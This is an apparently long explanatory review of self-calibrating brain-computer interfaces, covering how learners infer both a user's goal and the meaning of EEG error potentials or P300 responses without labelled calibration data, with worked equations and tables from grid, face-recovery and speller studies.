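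A rare label still causes trouble in both methods, because the learner must estimate its distribution from very few examples. Each EEG signal in these papers contains 34 numbers, so with only five examples of "correct", the estimated centre could lie far from the true one and make two overlapping groups look separate. Shrinkage reduces this error but can't replace the missing examples, so the learner does better if it chooses actions that produce both labels under all the leading hypotheses.

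### Why uncertainty about the task is not enough

In active learning, a learner selects the examples or actions it expects to be most informative, usually by looking for disagreement among the likely tasks. If it already has a decoder, it should take an action that some likely tasks label "correct" and others label "wrong", since the teacher's answer will then be evidence against one of the two groups.

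This rule fails in the T-shaped world for a learner without a decoder. A move left or right is correct under one goal and wrong under the other, so the rule keeps the learner in the bar, where each new signal fits both explanations. Looking for actions that are correct under both goals or wrong under both also fails, because it keeps the learner in the trunk.

In *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions*, Grizou and colleagues solve this by comparing the signals that each hypothesis predicts, and not just the labels. Each task has its own decoder, trained on its own labels, and therefore its own prediction of where the next signal will fall:

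| Moves so far | Next move | Prediction under G1 | Prediction under G2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only left and right | Left | "correct", right side | "wrong", right side |
| Only left and right | Down | "wrong", left side | "wrong", right side |
| Only up and down | Up | "correct", right side | "correct", right side |
| Only up and down | Left | "correct", right side | "wrong", left side |

After moving only left and right, the learner gains nothing from another move to the left, because it observes only the signal, and both goals predict the same signal with different meanings. A move down the trunk is informative because the two goals predict different signals for it, even though they agree on the move's meaning. For the same reason, a learner that has moved only up and down should go to the bar.

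### Measuring the disagreement

Comparing the predicted distributions in full, for every action in every square, would take too much computation. Grizou and colleagues therefore test the predictions on signals that the learner has already received. For a task ξ, an action *a* in state *s* and a past signal *e*, they calculate

J_ξ(s, a, e) = Σ_{l_c} Σ_l p(e | l_c, θ) · p(l_c | l, θ) · p(l | s, a, ξ).

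This is the pseudo-likelihood for a single signal, with the decoder θ that belongs to task ξ. It expresses how well *e* would fit if the learner took action *a* and received that signal again. The disagreement about the action is the weighted variance of J across the tasks, averaged over past signals:

U(s, a) ≈ Σ_e p(e) · Var_ξ[J_ξ(s, a, e)].

The weights in the variance are the values W(ξ) from the decision rule, so disagreement between the leading tasks affects it most. Every past signal in the sum has the same probability p(e). In the simulations, the learner drew 20 signals at random from its history. Even with 20 signals, the learner needs 62,500 values of J each time it evaluates a whole grid with 25 squares, five actions and 25 tasks.

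For example, suppose the learner in the T-shaped world has moved only left and right, and the two goals have equal weight. The decoders are reliable, and each gives a point a density of 0.30 under the label that matches the point's side of the plane and 0.05 under the other label. The teacher misjudges one action in ten. For a past signal on the right side and another move to the left, J is 0.275 under both goals, so the variance is 0. For the same signal and a move down, J is 0.075 under G1 and 0.275 under G2, so the variance is 0.01. Signals on the left side give the same two variances. The move down therefore scores higher on the measure.

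Measuring only disagreement about labels gives the opposite ranking. The probability that a move to the left is correct is 0.9 under G1 and 0.1 under G2, so the variance is 0.16. The probability that a move down is correct is 0.1 under both goals, so the variance is 0.

If the learner already knows the decoder, the measure reduces to ordinary active learning. All the tasks then share one decoder. Let q_c(e) and q_w(e) be the probabilities of signal *e* when the teacher means "correct" and "wrong", with the decoder's reliability included. For each task,

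J_ξ(s, a, e) = q_w(e) + [q_c(e) − q_w(e)] · p(correct | s, a, ξ).

Only the last factor differs between tasks, so the variance is

Var_ξ[J_ξ(s, a, e)] = [q_c(e) − q_w(e)]² · Var_ξ[p(correct | s, a, ξ)].

Averaging over the past signals makes the squared term the same for every action, so the ranking of actions depends only on how much the tasks disagree about the label. Grizou and colleagues point out that Lopes, Cederborg and Oudeyer used this measure in 2011 for a learner that could already interpret some of the signs.

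The learner can't jump to the most informative square, so it also has to plan a route. It treats U as a reward for exploring and computes the sequence of moves that will collect the most reward. This route can pass through several uninformative squares to reach an informative one.

### The earlier measure

*Calibration-Free BCI Based Control* compares the predicted signals more directly. For every pair of tasks *i* and *j*, Grizou and colleagues calculate the similarity S_ij(s, a) between the distributions of signals that the two tasks predict after action *a* in state *s*. The uncertainty is

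U(s, a) = − Σ_i Σ_j S_ij(s, a) · p(ξ_i) · p(ξ_j),

where p(ξ) is the current probability of each task. An action scores high when likely tasks predict dissimilar signals.

Comparing full distributions for every state and action was too slow for real-time use, so they compared only the centres. This did not affect the results in their tests, but it ignores how far the signals spread. Two pairs of centres the same distance apart count the same, even if the signals around one pair are tightly grouped and those around the other overlap almost completely. The measure based on J accounts for both the spread and the decoder's reliability, but it depends on a small sample of past signals. In the T-shaped world, the two measures lead to the same choices because both compare predicted signals and not just labels.

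### Does planning help?

Grizou and colleagues compared four ways of choosing actions in the five-by-five grid, using artificial signals of 30 numbers each. A greedy learner always followed the best route for the task that currently looked most likely. A second learner moved at random, a third looked only for disagreement about the task, and a fourth used the joint measure. Each had up to 500 steps to identify its first goal.

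The joint measure needed fewer steps than any other, including the measure of task uncertainty alone. The greedy learner rarely identified a goal. It takes only actions that are correct under the task it considers most likely, so under that task it collects no new examples of signals that mean "wrong". This probably explains much of its failure, because a decoder with examples of only one meaning can't reveal an inconsistency.

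Random movement worked quite well. Grizou and colleagues attribute this to the open grid, where a learner that moves at random collects information about both what the signals mean and where the hypotheses differ. The counts for pairs of goals support this explanation. For two corners on the same side, half of all moves have the same label under both goals and half have opposite labels, so a random walk soon produces plenty of each. Grizou and colleagues expect planning to make a bigger difference in a complex maze, where a random walk could take a long time to reach the few informative places.

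*Calibration-Free BCI Based Control* compared learners using real EEG recordings from ten people, each of whom had judged a device's actions in two control problems. For each person and problem, Grizou and colleagues simulated 20 runs of up to 400 steps, drawing a recorded signal with the appropriate meaning after every action. The learner that used uncertainty about both task and signals was again the fastest. The purely greedy learner never identified a goal, but versions that replaced 10% or 50% of the greedy moves with random ones did. The learner that looked for disagreement about the task alone again performed poorly.

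Two features of these experiments limit the conclusion. Every learner switched to the greedy strategy once it was confident, so the comparisons measure how quickly each one identified a goal, not how efficiently it then reached it. The signals also came from a stored set, so exploring could not tire or confuse the teacher. Iturrate and colleagues later used a planner of this kind with eight people, but there was no comparison group without it, so the experiment could not show how much it helped. They suspect it may have confused some participants, because it sometimes moved the cursor to reduce uncertainty when the person expected the cursor to approach the goal.

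### What later work says about symmetry

The 2014 paper on unlabelled instructions ended with an open question about how symmetry, size and other properties of a task affect learning. The 2015 experiment kept the open five-by-five grid, so it didn't test the prediction about mazes. When Grizou presented the Open Vault Challenge in 2019, he still singled out planning under uncertainty as a particularly interesting problem.

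On symmetry itself, Iturrate and colleagues offer a partial answer. They report that the goal-reached action is enough to separate mirror-image goals in their grid, but that symmetrical tasks such as opposite corners remain hard to tell apart in general. They also add some prior knowledge about the signals. EEG recordings have higher power on average after an error than after a correct action, where power is the sum of the squares of the numbers in the signal. They multiply each task's pseudo-likelihood by the ratio

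average power of signals labelled "wrong" / average power of signals labelled "correct".

This favours the true reading over the inverted one, since swapping the labels inverts the ratio. A learner could similarly reject the inverted reading if it knew that one meaning was much rarer than the other.

The power ratio is a weak tie-breaker, though, because it enters the score only once, no matter how many signals the learner has. Suppose that signals for "wrong" have 1.5 times the power of signals for "correct". If two tasks are perfectly mirrored, the true one then scores 1.5² = 2.25 times as high as the other, which gives W = 2.25/3.25, or about 0.69. Reaching the threshold of 0.9 that Grizou and colleagues used in their 2014 simulations would require a power ratio of 3. With a smaller ratio, the learner still needs an action that has the same label under both tasks.

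## How well does it work with brain signals?

Error-related potentials have been the main brain signals used to test self-calibration. Researchers first described them in the early 1990s, in people who had just made a mistake in a fast-choice task. *Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014) explains that a similar response appears when someone watches another person or a machine make a mistake.

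When a brain-computer interface misreads its user, the EEG over the front and centre of the scalp differs from the EEG after a correct action. The difference has a positive peak about 200 milliseconds after the person sees the outcome, a larger negative peak at about 250, and another large positive peak at about 320. This response is easiest to see in an average over many recordings, because single recordings are much noisier.

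This signal suits the joint problem for three reasons. People produce it involuntarily and without training, so they don't have to remember a vocabulary. It reflects the person's judgment of the action the machine has just taken, so every task hypothesis implies a label for the signal. The time of the action also determines which stretch of EEG to read.

The signal also seems fairly steady. Chavarriaga and colleagues cite two studies in which decoders worked as well several months after calibration as at first. This helps a method that assumes a consistent teacher, but it also weakens the argument that users need constant recalibration. When six people watched a moving cursor, a simulated robot and a real robot, the shape and size of the response stayed much the same across the three tasks, but its timing shifted.

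However, the response is weaker when errors are common, and in people who only watch a device rather than control it. The effect of error frequency matters for self-calibration because the learner makes fewer errors as it learns, so the signal for "wrong" may change slightly over a session. Yasuhara and Nambu (2025), in *Error-related potentials during multitasking involving sensorimotor control*, describe the effect of context on detecting these signals as poorly understood, especially when people do two things at once.

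There is some evidence that people who might need such a device still produce error potentials. In one experiment with a spelling interface, six people with motor disabilities, five of them with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), used these signals to correct misread letters. The participants with ALS had responses similar to those of healthy people. Participants in the self-calibration experiments, by contrast, were mostly in their twenties.

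### Recorded EEG against ordinary calibration

In *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions*, Grizou and colleagues first tried their consistency score on EEG from an earlier study, whose participants had watched a device move towards or away from a goal. They used two electrodes and the half-second from 200 to 700 milliseconds after each action, giving 34 numbers per signal. The task was again the five-by-five grid. For 500 steps, a simulated teacher answered each of the learner's actions with a recording of the matching kind, towards or away from the goal.

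For comparison, the researchers gave other learners an ordinary calibration that used up the first 200, 300 or 400 steps. Four-fifths of the calibration examples meant "correct" and one-fifth meant "wrong". These learners then kept the same decoder for the rest of the run.

The table groups the recordings by the accuracy a decoder reaches when it has the true labels, and shows how often the first task a learner settled on was correct.

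| Accuracy with true labels | Self-calibration | Calibration, range over the three lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 100% | 23–50% |
| 60–70% | 100% | 31–41% |
| 70–80% | 100% | 32–55% |
| 80–90% | 100% | 53–57% |
| 90–100% | 100% | 73–76% |

Self-calibration took longer on poor recordings, but it didn't settle on a wrong first task. In one run with recordings of 80% quality, the learner identified its first task at step 85 and its second at step 134. A learner with a 400-step calibration would still have been collecting examples at that point. On the best recordings, the self-calibrating learner completed about 20 tasks in 500 steps, against more than 30 with artificial signals of the same quality. A learner with a 200-step calibration completed about as many tasks correctly but made many more mistakes.

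The calibrated learners did surprisingly badly. Even on recordings where a decoder can be right more than nine times in ten, about a quarter of the first tasks they identified were wrong. This may be partly because only 40 of the 200 calibration examples meant "wrong", which is very few for estimating a distribution over 34 numbers. The calibrated learners were probably overconfident, since a learner that allowed for the decoder's unreliability could have waited for more evidence before choosing.

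The calibrated learners also couldn't recover, because their decoders were frozen, while the self-calibrating learner kept updating its own. A calibrated learner could also keep updating its decoder, but the comparison doesn't include one that does. The result therefore shows that continuing to learn during use helps, but not that starting without labels is better than starting with some.

### Four people in live control

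Recordings cannot react to what the learner does, so in *Calibration-Free BCI Based Control*, Grizou and colleagues connected four people, aged 25 to 28, directly to the learner. Each person did five runs of 200 actions (ten minutes), with a new random target each run, and silently judged one action every three seconds. The learner scored tasks by the overlap between the two groups of signals and accepted a target when its estimated probability reached 99%.

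The method found the right target in all 20 runs. The runs took 85 steps on average, a little over four minutes, and ranged from 47 to 157 steps. The quickest participant averaged 67 steps and the slowest 100. Even the slowest run finished well before a standard calibration normally would.

Twenty runs are too few to say how often the method fails. If the runs were independent, a method that picked a wrong target 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 20 runs. The runs also tested only whether the learner could find one target, not what happens over a long session, when a mistake about one target supplies false labels for the next. Iturrate and colleagues later replaced this scoring method because overconfident estimates could make it fail.

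The researchers tested longer sessions offline, using recordings from ten other people. When a decoder given the true labels could reach at least 75% accuracy, the self-calibrating learner generally labeled more than 90% of the signals correctly. Its labels can be more accurate than the decoder because it uses all the signals together to choose a task, then labels each signal according to that task. If the task is right, even a signal too noisy to read gets the label that a careful teacher would have meant.

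### Eight people over 50 minutes

In the 2015 grid experiment, the harder live test, eight participants each judged 500 actions. Whenever the cursor reached a target, whether or not it was the correct one, a new target appeared. Iturrate and colleagues used the prediction-based score from the study of recorded EEG and the power ratio that helps against inverted readings.

All eight participants gained some control. For each of them, the share of wrong cursor moves fell even before the cursor reached its first target. Reaching the first target took 165 steps on average, about nine minutes of cursor movement, or 16 to 17 minutes with the rests. Later targets took about 60 steps each, because by then the learner had labels for its past signals.

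Together, the participants reached 55 correct targets and 12 wrong ones, an error rate of about 18%. Choosing squares at random would give an error rate of 96%, so the EEG clearly guided the cursor. But a user would notice errors on nearly one in five targets, and the error rate was much higher for some participants.

The researchers compared this with ordinary calibration by running simulations on the same recordings. For each person, they trained a decoder on labelled examples until its accuracy stopped rising, then let it control the cursor for the rest of the 500 steps. They repeated this 100 times and averaged the results.

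| Participant | Live self-calibration: steps to first target | Correct targets | Wrong targets | Simulated calibration: steps to first target | Correct targets | Wrong targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 16 | 2 | 240 | 10.3 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 131 | 9 | 1 | 287 | 5.5 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 265 | 3 | 1 | 324 | 1.8 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 232 | 2 | 2 | 337 | 0.6 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 132 | 5 | 3 | 318 | 2.6 | 0.02 |
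| 6 | 142 | 10 | 0 | 340 | 4.6 | 0.09 |
| 7 | 79 | 4 | 3 | 310 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 240 | 6 | 0 | 290 | 5.9 | 0.05 |
| Mean | 165 | 6.88 | 1.50 | 306 | 3.97 | 0.10 |

The steps for the calibrated cursor include calibration. For all eight people, self-calibration reached its first target sooner and reached more correct targets, although the difference is negligible for the last participant.

The self-calibrating cursor also made far more mistakes than the calibrated one, which got only about one in 40 targets wrong. This reverses the 2014 result with recorded EEG, where the calibrated learners made the mistakes and self-calibration made none on its first task. Together, the two studies don't settle which approach is more accurate.

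Some of the difference in 2015 may come from how readily each cursor settled on a target. Participants 4 and 7 are the clearest cases. For them, the calibrated cursor reached a correct target less than once per session, but it seldom reached a wrong one either. The self-calibrating cursor reached six correct targets and five wrong ones for the two of them combined. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious the consequences of a mistake are, since this many errors might be acceptable in a game but hardly in controlling a wheelchair.

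Iturrate and colleagues suggest several causes for the wrong targets. The decoder is unstable at the start, and a cursor that reaches more targets has more chances to fail. The cursor's exploratory moves may also have confused the participants. The simulated comparison leaves out this last cause because it uses recorded signals, which the simulated cursor's moves cannot affect.

More than 90% of the inferred labels were correct for every participant, even those whose signals a decoder trained on the true labels classified with less than 60% accuracy. For five participants, the decoder trained on the inferred labels was about as accurate as one trained on the true labels. For the other three, the labeling mistakes lowered accuracy by about 8% on average.

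Only three people actually went through both procedures, having done a standard calibration in an earlier study. Their signals and decoding accuracy were similar in the two studies. Accuracy was slightly higher with self-calibration, which the researchers attribute to practice. With self-calibration, these three people reached an average of eight targets each in about as many steps as their standard calibration had taken. The researchers acknowledge that three people are too few to show that the methods are equally good.

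The number of calibration examples people needed was unrelated to how long they waited for their first target under self-calibration, though it had seemed reasonable to expect a link. This makes it hard to tell in advance who will do well without calibration. As a compromise, Iturrate and colleagues propose starting with a few minutes of ordinary calibration and then switching to the self-calibrating method. They think some of their participants would have benefited from this.

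### From 25 squares to any face

All these experiments needed a short list of possible goals and a signal with two meanings. *Self-Calibrating BCIs* (Grizou, de la Torre-Ortiz and Ruotsalo, 2025) drops both requirements. Its algorithm, CURSOR, tries to recover a face that a person has in mind from EEG recorded while the person looks at other faces. It does so without the labelled data that earlier systems used.

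The faces come from a generator, a neural network that turns a list of 512 numbers into a picture of a face. Each face is a point in a 512-dimensional space, and similar faces tend to lie close together. The target can be any point in this space, so nobody could list all the candidates.

This experiment also replaced the error potential with another EEG response, the P300, which occurs when someone sees a rare picture they are looking out for. Each participant memorised a target face and then watched a stream of faces, two per second, silently counting those that showed the same person. Grizou and colleagues assume that the response varies with how closely a picture resembles the target, so a signal's meaning is a distance from the target rather than a label such as "correct" or "wrong".

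Thirty-one people took part, and the researchers excluded two because their data was corrupted. The remaining 29 provided 9,234 pairs of a face and an EEG response. Each response consists of 203 numbers, one for each of 29 electrodes in each of seven time windows.

### How CURSOR scores a face

CURSOR tries out hypothetical targets, much as the earlier methods tried goal squares.

Let zᵢ be the *i*-th face that the person saw, eᵢ the EEG response to it, and *h* a hypothetical target. The calculation has five steps:

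1. Compute the distance from *h* to every face that the person saw, dᵢ = ‖h − zᵢ‖. These distances are the labels that *h* implies.
2. Train a regression, a model that predicts a number, to predict dᵢ from eᵢ.
3. Measure its typical error on pairs left out of the training. The measure is the root-mean-square error, or RMSE.
4. Shuffle the EEG responses so that they no longer belong to the right faces, and repeat steps 2 and 3.
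5. Divide the second error by the first:

S(h) = RMSE with shuffled pairs / RMSE with true pairs.

A score of 1 means that the EEG didn't help predict the distances from *h*, and a higher score means that it helped more. The score should be highest for the face the person had in mind, because the brain was comparing the pictures to that face.

The shuffling corrects for hypotheses that are easy to predict without any EEG. If *h* is a face so far from all the pictures that every distance is between 99 and 101, a model that always predicts 100 is never wrong by more than 1. Its error will be lower than that of a good decoder for the true target, whose distances range from 0 to 46, so comparing raw errors would favour the remote face. Standardising the distances helps only partly, since their distribution still differs between hypotheses. Shuffling the responses, however, leaves the remote face's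 error at about 1, so its score is also about 1. If the true target has an error of 13 with shuffled pairs and 12 with true ones, its score is higher, at 13/12, or about 1.08. Remote faces are a version of the problem with wrong tasks that label nearly every action "wrong" and so look consistent.

The real advantage is about as small as in this example. Even a neural network tuned with the true distances had an error of 0.91, on a scale where always guessing the average gives about 1. A single response therefore gives very little information about how close a face is to the target, so CURSOR has to combine thousands of responses.

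### What it recovered

Grizou and colleagues first gave CURSOR 60 candidate faces, which included the target and varied in their distance from it. With plain linear regression as the decoder, the scores fell with distance from the target (average correlation −0.77). The target's average rank was 6.63, compared with about 30 for random guessing. The top-ranked face was on average 2.90 away from the target, compared with about 21 or 22 for two control versions that couldn't use the EEG.

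The other kinds of regression did worse. A neural network with standard settings ranked the target 22nd on average, and a support vector regression ranked it 16th. When the researchers tuned the support vector regression on labelled data, it got better at predicting distances but much worse at ranking, with the target 43rd on average. They don't have a full explanation for this. It matters in practice because a user without labels can't directly check which decoder to trust.

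In a second test, CURSOR had to search for the face without a set of candidates to choose from. To make the search manageable, the researchers compressed each EEG response to 20 numbers and each face to 10. A search program then proposed faces, scored them and moved towards the better ones for 1,000 rounds. The result was on average 0.93 away from the target, while the controls ended up more than 22 away.

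To find out how visible these distances are, the researchers tested 53 other people. Each person saw a face for a second and a half, then had half a second to look at the same face beside a different one before picking the original. When the two faces were 1.6 apart, people chose wrongly 50% of the time, which is chance. At 3.6 they were wrong 38% of the time, and at 16.3 only 4%. A face 0.93 from the target should therefore be indistinguishable from it at a glance. The check is indirect because it measured how well people tell faces apart at set distances and did not test each face CURSOR had produced.

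### Why this is not yet mind-reading

The most important qualification is that Grizou and colleagues kept the participants' EEG but replaced the pictures they had seen. The method needs many responses to one target, and the 29 participants had different target faces in mind. For each new target, the researchers generated faces at the same distances from it as the original faces were from the original target. If a participant had seen a face 12 away from their target, the new dataset contained a face 12 away from the new target. The researchers made ten such datasets for each of 17 targets, 170 in all.

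This means that no one was looking at the faces in these datasets while their EEG was being recorded. The procedure also assumes that only a face's distance from the target affects the response. A real person's response might depend on *how* the face differs, for instance more on hair colour than on chin shape, and the regenerated data would lose any such pattern. CURSOR then measures similarity with the same distance function that the researchers used to generate the faces. So the tests show that the score can find a target with realistic EEG noise when the assumption holds, but they are weaker evidence that the assumption holds for a given person.

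The pictures also made the search easier. About 28% lay within a distance of 5 from the target, which a device that didn't know the target could hardly arrange. These near pictures were important. CURSOR could still find a face within 5 of the target when the researchers removed all the pictures within 10, but not when they removed a wider band. When they removed pictures at random instead, about 2,000 pairs were enough. But the position of the pictures alone doesn't reveal the target, because the controls used the same pictures and failed.

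CURSOR also needs a lot of data. At two pictures a second, one person would have to watch for 77 minutes without a break to provide 9,234 responses, and the P300 may weaken with repetition. The researchers call the amount of data a major limitation for practical use and suggest choosing the pictures more cleverly could reduce it. They used a single face generator and did not test whether the method works in real time or carries over from one person to another.

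Grizou and colleagues also raise a privacy concern: such methods could infer what people intend without their consent. Self-calibration removes a small protection, since the usual calibration requires a person to cooperate by providing labelled examples. The participants in this study cooperated by memorising a face and counting it, so it is unclear how much the method could recover from someone who refused. The researchers call for ways to explain what such a system has inferred and how confident it should be.

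### Live systems since 2015

The eight-person experiment appears to remain the largest live test of self-calibration with error potentials. Recent work on these signals has mostly returned to decoders trained beforehand on signals with known meanings. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), for example, such a decoder estimates how likely a person is to see a simulated robot arm's action as an error, and the arm's learning program uses the estimate as an extra reward. The success rate rose from 22% to 37% at the best of five settings and fell to 14% at the worst. Results varied so much between runs that the gain is uncertain.

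Calibration is still needed, however. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) still lists calibration for each user, or adaptation during use, among the obstacles to wider use of earlier systems. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) avoids reading the brain during use. It trains a model to predict people's EEG responses from pictures of a driving scene, then uses the predictions as part of the reward for a self-driving program. Another approach is to train the decoder on other people's signals or on simulated ones.

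The most impressive recent results in live use come from electrodes inside the brain, which give much clearer signals than electrodes on the scalp. A man with ALS used an implant developed at the University of California, Davis, at home for nearly two years. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, reports that he could use it without researchers present. According to a Chinese news report by 赵 (2026), *在家也能用的脑机装置问世*, he used it for more than 3,800 hours and produced 183,060 sentences, at an average of 56 words a minute. The system still calibrates, but faster than earlier ones and partly in the background during use.

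Background calibration can use a milder form of the idea behind the grid experiments. Stanford's *Using a probabilistic model to infer target labels for unsupervised BCI recalibration* describes a cursor decoder that infers where the user was aiming and treats the inferred target as a label. Such a decoder adapts an interpretation of the signals that already works, whereas the learner in the grid experiments had to find one from scratch.

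## What if only the frequency of each meaning is known?

Designers of brain-controlled spellers know beforehand how often each meaning will occur, which gives them an advantage in the joint problem. In the classic design, from 1988, a screen shows a six-by-six grid of letters and other symbols. The rows and columns flash one at a time in random order while the person concentrates on one letter. A flash that contains this letter is a rare event the person is waiting for, so it produces the P300, the brain response that CURSOR also used. Each round has 12 flashes, one for each row and column, and two of them contain the wanted letter, so one flash in six is a target whichever letter the person wants.

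The letter is the task, and the learner doesn't know which kind of response means "that one". Each possible letter implies a label for every flash, "target" if the flash contained the letter and "non-target" if it didn't. Sosulski and Tangermann (2023) point out in *UMM* that there are about 75 billion ways to pick ten targets out of 60 flashes. Only 36 of them correspond to a letter in the grid.

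### Why one in six excludes the inverted reading

Suppose a learner could sort 600 responses cleanly into a group of 100 and a group of 500. The speller made only 100 target flashes, so the smaller group must mean "that one". This rules out the inverted reading, in which the 500 would be the targets. If half of all flashes were targets, both groups would contain 300 responses, and the learner couldn't tell them apart by size.

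Real responses are too noisy to sort like this, but the same imbalance shows up in averages. Let δ be the average response to a target minus the average response to a non-target. For any letter, the learner can average the responses to the flashes that contained it and subtract the average of the rest. Without noise, one round of 12 flashes gives these results:

| Letter the learner tries | True targets among flashes with that letter | True targets among the other flashes | Difference between the averages |
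|---|---|---|---|
| The wanted letter | 2 of 2 | 0 of 10 | δ |
| A letter in the same row or column | 1 of 2 | 1 of 10 | 0.4 δ |
| Any other letter | 0 of 2 | 2 of 10 | −0.2 δ |

The last row is an inverted reading, since the true targets are all in the group labelled "non-target". It is only a fifth as strong as the true reading. The labels would be completely inverted only if some letter flashed in exactly the ten flashes that leave out the wanted letter, and no letter flashes that often.

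### Expectation-maximisation

Kindermans, Verstraeten and Schrauwen (2012), in *A Bayesian Model for Exploiting Application Constraints to Enable Unsupervised Training*, described what they believed was the first P300 speller to learn without any labelled data. They used expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. Here the hidden part is the row and column of each letter the person spelled. The learner proceeds as follows:

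1. Start with a random decoder, a list of weights that turns each EEG response into one number. The number should be high for targets and low for non-targets.
2. Use the decoder to calculate, for each spelled letter, how probable each row and each column is.
3. Train a new decoder on all the possible labellings, giving each one a weight equal to its probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

Step 2 uses the layout of the speller. The speller usually repeats its round of flashes up to 15 times per letter, and the row containing the wanted letter stays the same throughout. Kindermans and colleagues compare this to a multiple-choice exam in which the same option is correct for every question.

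The procedure gradually improves its starting decoder, so a bad start can lead to one with the labels swapped. The researchers therefore pair each random decoder with its mirror image, which has the sign of every weight reversed, so that if one is slightly worse than chance, the other should be slightly better. The learner tries ten such pairs and keeps the decoder that makes the data most likely. In a test with 100 random starts, the likelihood clearly separated the good decoders from the swapped and useless ones.

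On recordings from 22 people, with 15 rounds per letter, the method got 98.8% of letters right when it could analyse a whole recording before answering, compared with 98.1% for a standard calibrated speller. When the learner started from nothing and had to answer letter by letter, it got 93.1% right with 15 rounds, 85.6% with ten and 61.2% with five. With one starting pair instead of ten, accuracy with 15 rounds fell from 93.1% to 81.9%. The decoder tended to improve suddenly, within a few letters after a run of mistakes, and could then correct most of the earlier mistakes.

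*True Zero-Training Brain-Computer Interfacing* (Kindermans, Schreuder and colleagues, 2014) tested the method live on a harder speller that uses sound. Ten people sat inside a ring of six loudspeakers, each with its own tone, and silently counted how often the tone they wanted played. One tone in six was again a target. Each letter took two selections, one for a group of letters and one for the letter itself. The researchers reset the learner to a random state three times per person, with 30 selections after each reset.

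The learner got 67% of selections right, against 92.1% for a calibrated decoder. When the learner went back over each block of 30 selections at the end, its score rose to 80%. Calibration also took 30 selections, so a person using the learner already had a partly readable text by the time a calibrated speller could start. The researchers then joined each person's recordings into one long simulated session. After about 20 selections, or ten letters, the two methods no longer differed significantly. Near the end, the calibrated decoder, which stayed fixed, fell behind the learner.

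In three of the 30 live blocks, the learner never got three selections right in a row. In two of these, the participants reported that they couldn't ignore one of the unwanted tones. Such a tone makes up one in six of the tones played, just as the wanted tone does, so knowing that share doesn't help the learner tell the responses to the two apart. Kindermans and colleagues attribute the failures to short blocks and noisy signals. Their long simulation supports this, because the learner made only a few mistakes on these blocks when it had more data.

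### Learning from label proportions

Expectation-maximisation is not guaranteed to find the right decoder, even with unlimited data. Hübner, Verhoeven and colleagues (2017), in *Learning from label proportions in brain-computer interfaces*, obtained a guarantee by changing the flashes. Their speller mixes two sequences, and each letter lights up in three of every eight flashes in the first and two of every 18 in the second. Since it is known which sequence each flash belongs to, the learner can average the responses to each sequence even though the intended letter is unknown.

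Let μ₊ be the average response to a target and μ₋ the average response to a non-target. The averages for the two sequences are then

μ₁ = (3/8) μ₊ + (5/8) μ₋

μ₂ = (2/18) μ₊ + (16/18) μ₋.

The learner can measure μ₁ and μ₂, which leaves two equations with two unknowns. Subtracting the second from the first gives μ₁ − μ₂ = (19/72)(μ₊ − μ₋), and so

μ₊ − μ₋ = (72/19)(μ₁ − μ₂).

Putting this back into the second equation gives both averages:

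μ₋ = μ₂ − (8/19)(μ₁ − μ₂) ≈ 1.42 μ₂ − 0.42 μ₁

μ₊ = μ₂ + (64/19)(μ₁ − μ₂) ≈ 3.37 μ₁ − 2.37 μ₂.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one electrode records an average of 3.7 microvolts after flashes from the first sequence and 1.8 after flashes from the second. The difference is 1.9, so the average responses to targets and non-targets differ by 1.9 × 72/19 = 7.2 microvolts. The average response is then 1.0 to a non-target and 8.2 to a target. These averages show which response means "that one" before the learner has identified any letters. Swapping the two meanings would require the first sequence to contain fewer targets than the second, which the designer knows is false.

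The learner builds an ordinary linear decoder from the two averages and the overall variability of the EEG. It then adds up the decoder's outputs for each letter and chooses the letter with the highest total. The learner therefore has a decoder before it considers any task, whereas in consistency scoring it has to try out tasks to get one.

The guarantee requires more data because the formula for μ₊ multiplies any error in μ₁ by 3.37 and any error in μ₂ by 2.37. If all responses are equally noisy, the learner needs about eight times as many flashes to estimate the target average as precisely as it could with labels. Sequences with more extreme shares would reduce this number, but a target share of one half, for example, means lighting up half of the letters at once.

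The method also assumes that a target produces the same average response in both sequences. Brightness affects the response, so Hübner and colleagues added ten blank symbols to the grid, which let them light up 12 symbols in every flash. They also shuffled the two sequences together. In 26 statistical tests, two for each participant, they found one significant difference between the sequences. The guarantee holds only if responses don't drift over time, which the researchers admit is unrealistic for EEG.

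Thirteen people used the speller live, each copying a 63-character sentence three times, and the learner started from scratch each time. It got 84.5% of characters right. Its output was unreliable for roughly the first seven characters, which took about three minutes, and its accuracy after that was 90.2%. The method worked poorly for one participant, whose signals were weak. Spelling was slow for everyone, at no more than 2.4 characters a minute.

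Hübner and colleagues also ran expectation-maximisation on the same recordings. After five characters, it had produced an almost perfect decoder in some runs and a worse-than-chance one in others, while label proportions gave a moderately good decoder every time. After all 63 characters, expectation-maximisation gave the better decoder in most runs. Verhoeven, Hübner and colleagues therefore combined the two methods in *Improving zero-training brain-computer interfaces by mixing model estimators*. In a live test with twelve people, reported in *Unsupervised learning for brain computer interfaces* (2018), the combination got 85.7% of letters right in sentences of only 35 letters, where the unreliable early letters make up a larger share.

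### Choosing the letter with the largest difference

Sosulski and Tangermann's method, unsupervised mean-difference maximisation, uses the calculation in the first table directly. For every letter, the learner measures the distance between the two averages, then chooses the letter with the largest distance. The distance formula gives less weight to EEG features that vary a lot, and the learner can estimate this variability without labels.

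This is also consistency scoring, but with a simpler score. In their 2025 work on recovering faces, Grizou and colleagues describe the distance between averages as an approximation to the classification accuracy that other self-calibrating interfaces use. The score needs no earlier data, so the learner can use it on the first letter. The learner can also carry its averages over from letter to letter, giving more weight to letters it chose with confidence.

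Sosulski and Tangermann tested the method on replayed recordings from 108 people in five earlier experiments, not in live use. For the 25 people in the 2017 and 2018 experiments with label proportions, it got 3,651 of 3,654 letters right, with no unreliable phase at the start. In a dataset of 54 people, it got 99.6% of letters right, compared with 96.8% for the original calibrated speller.

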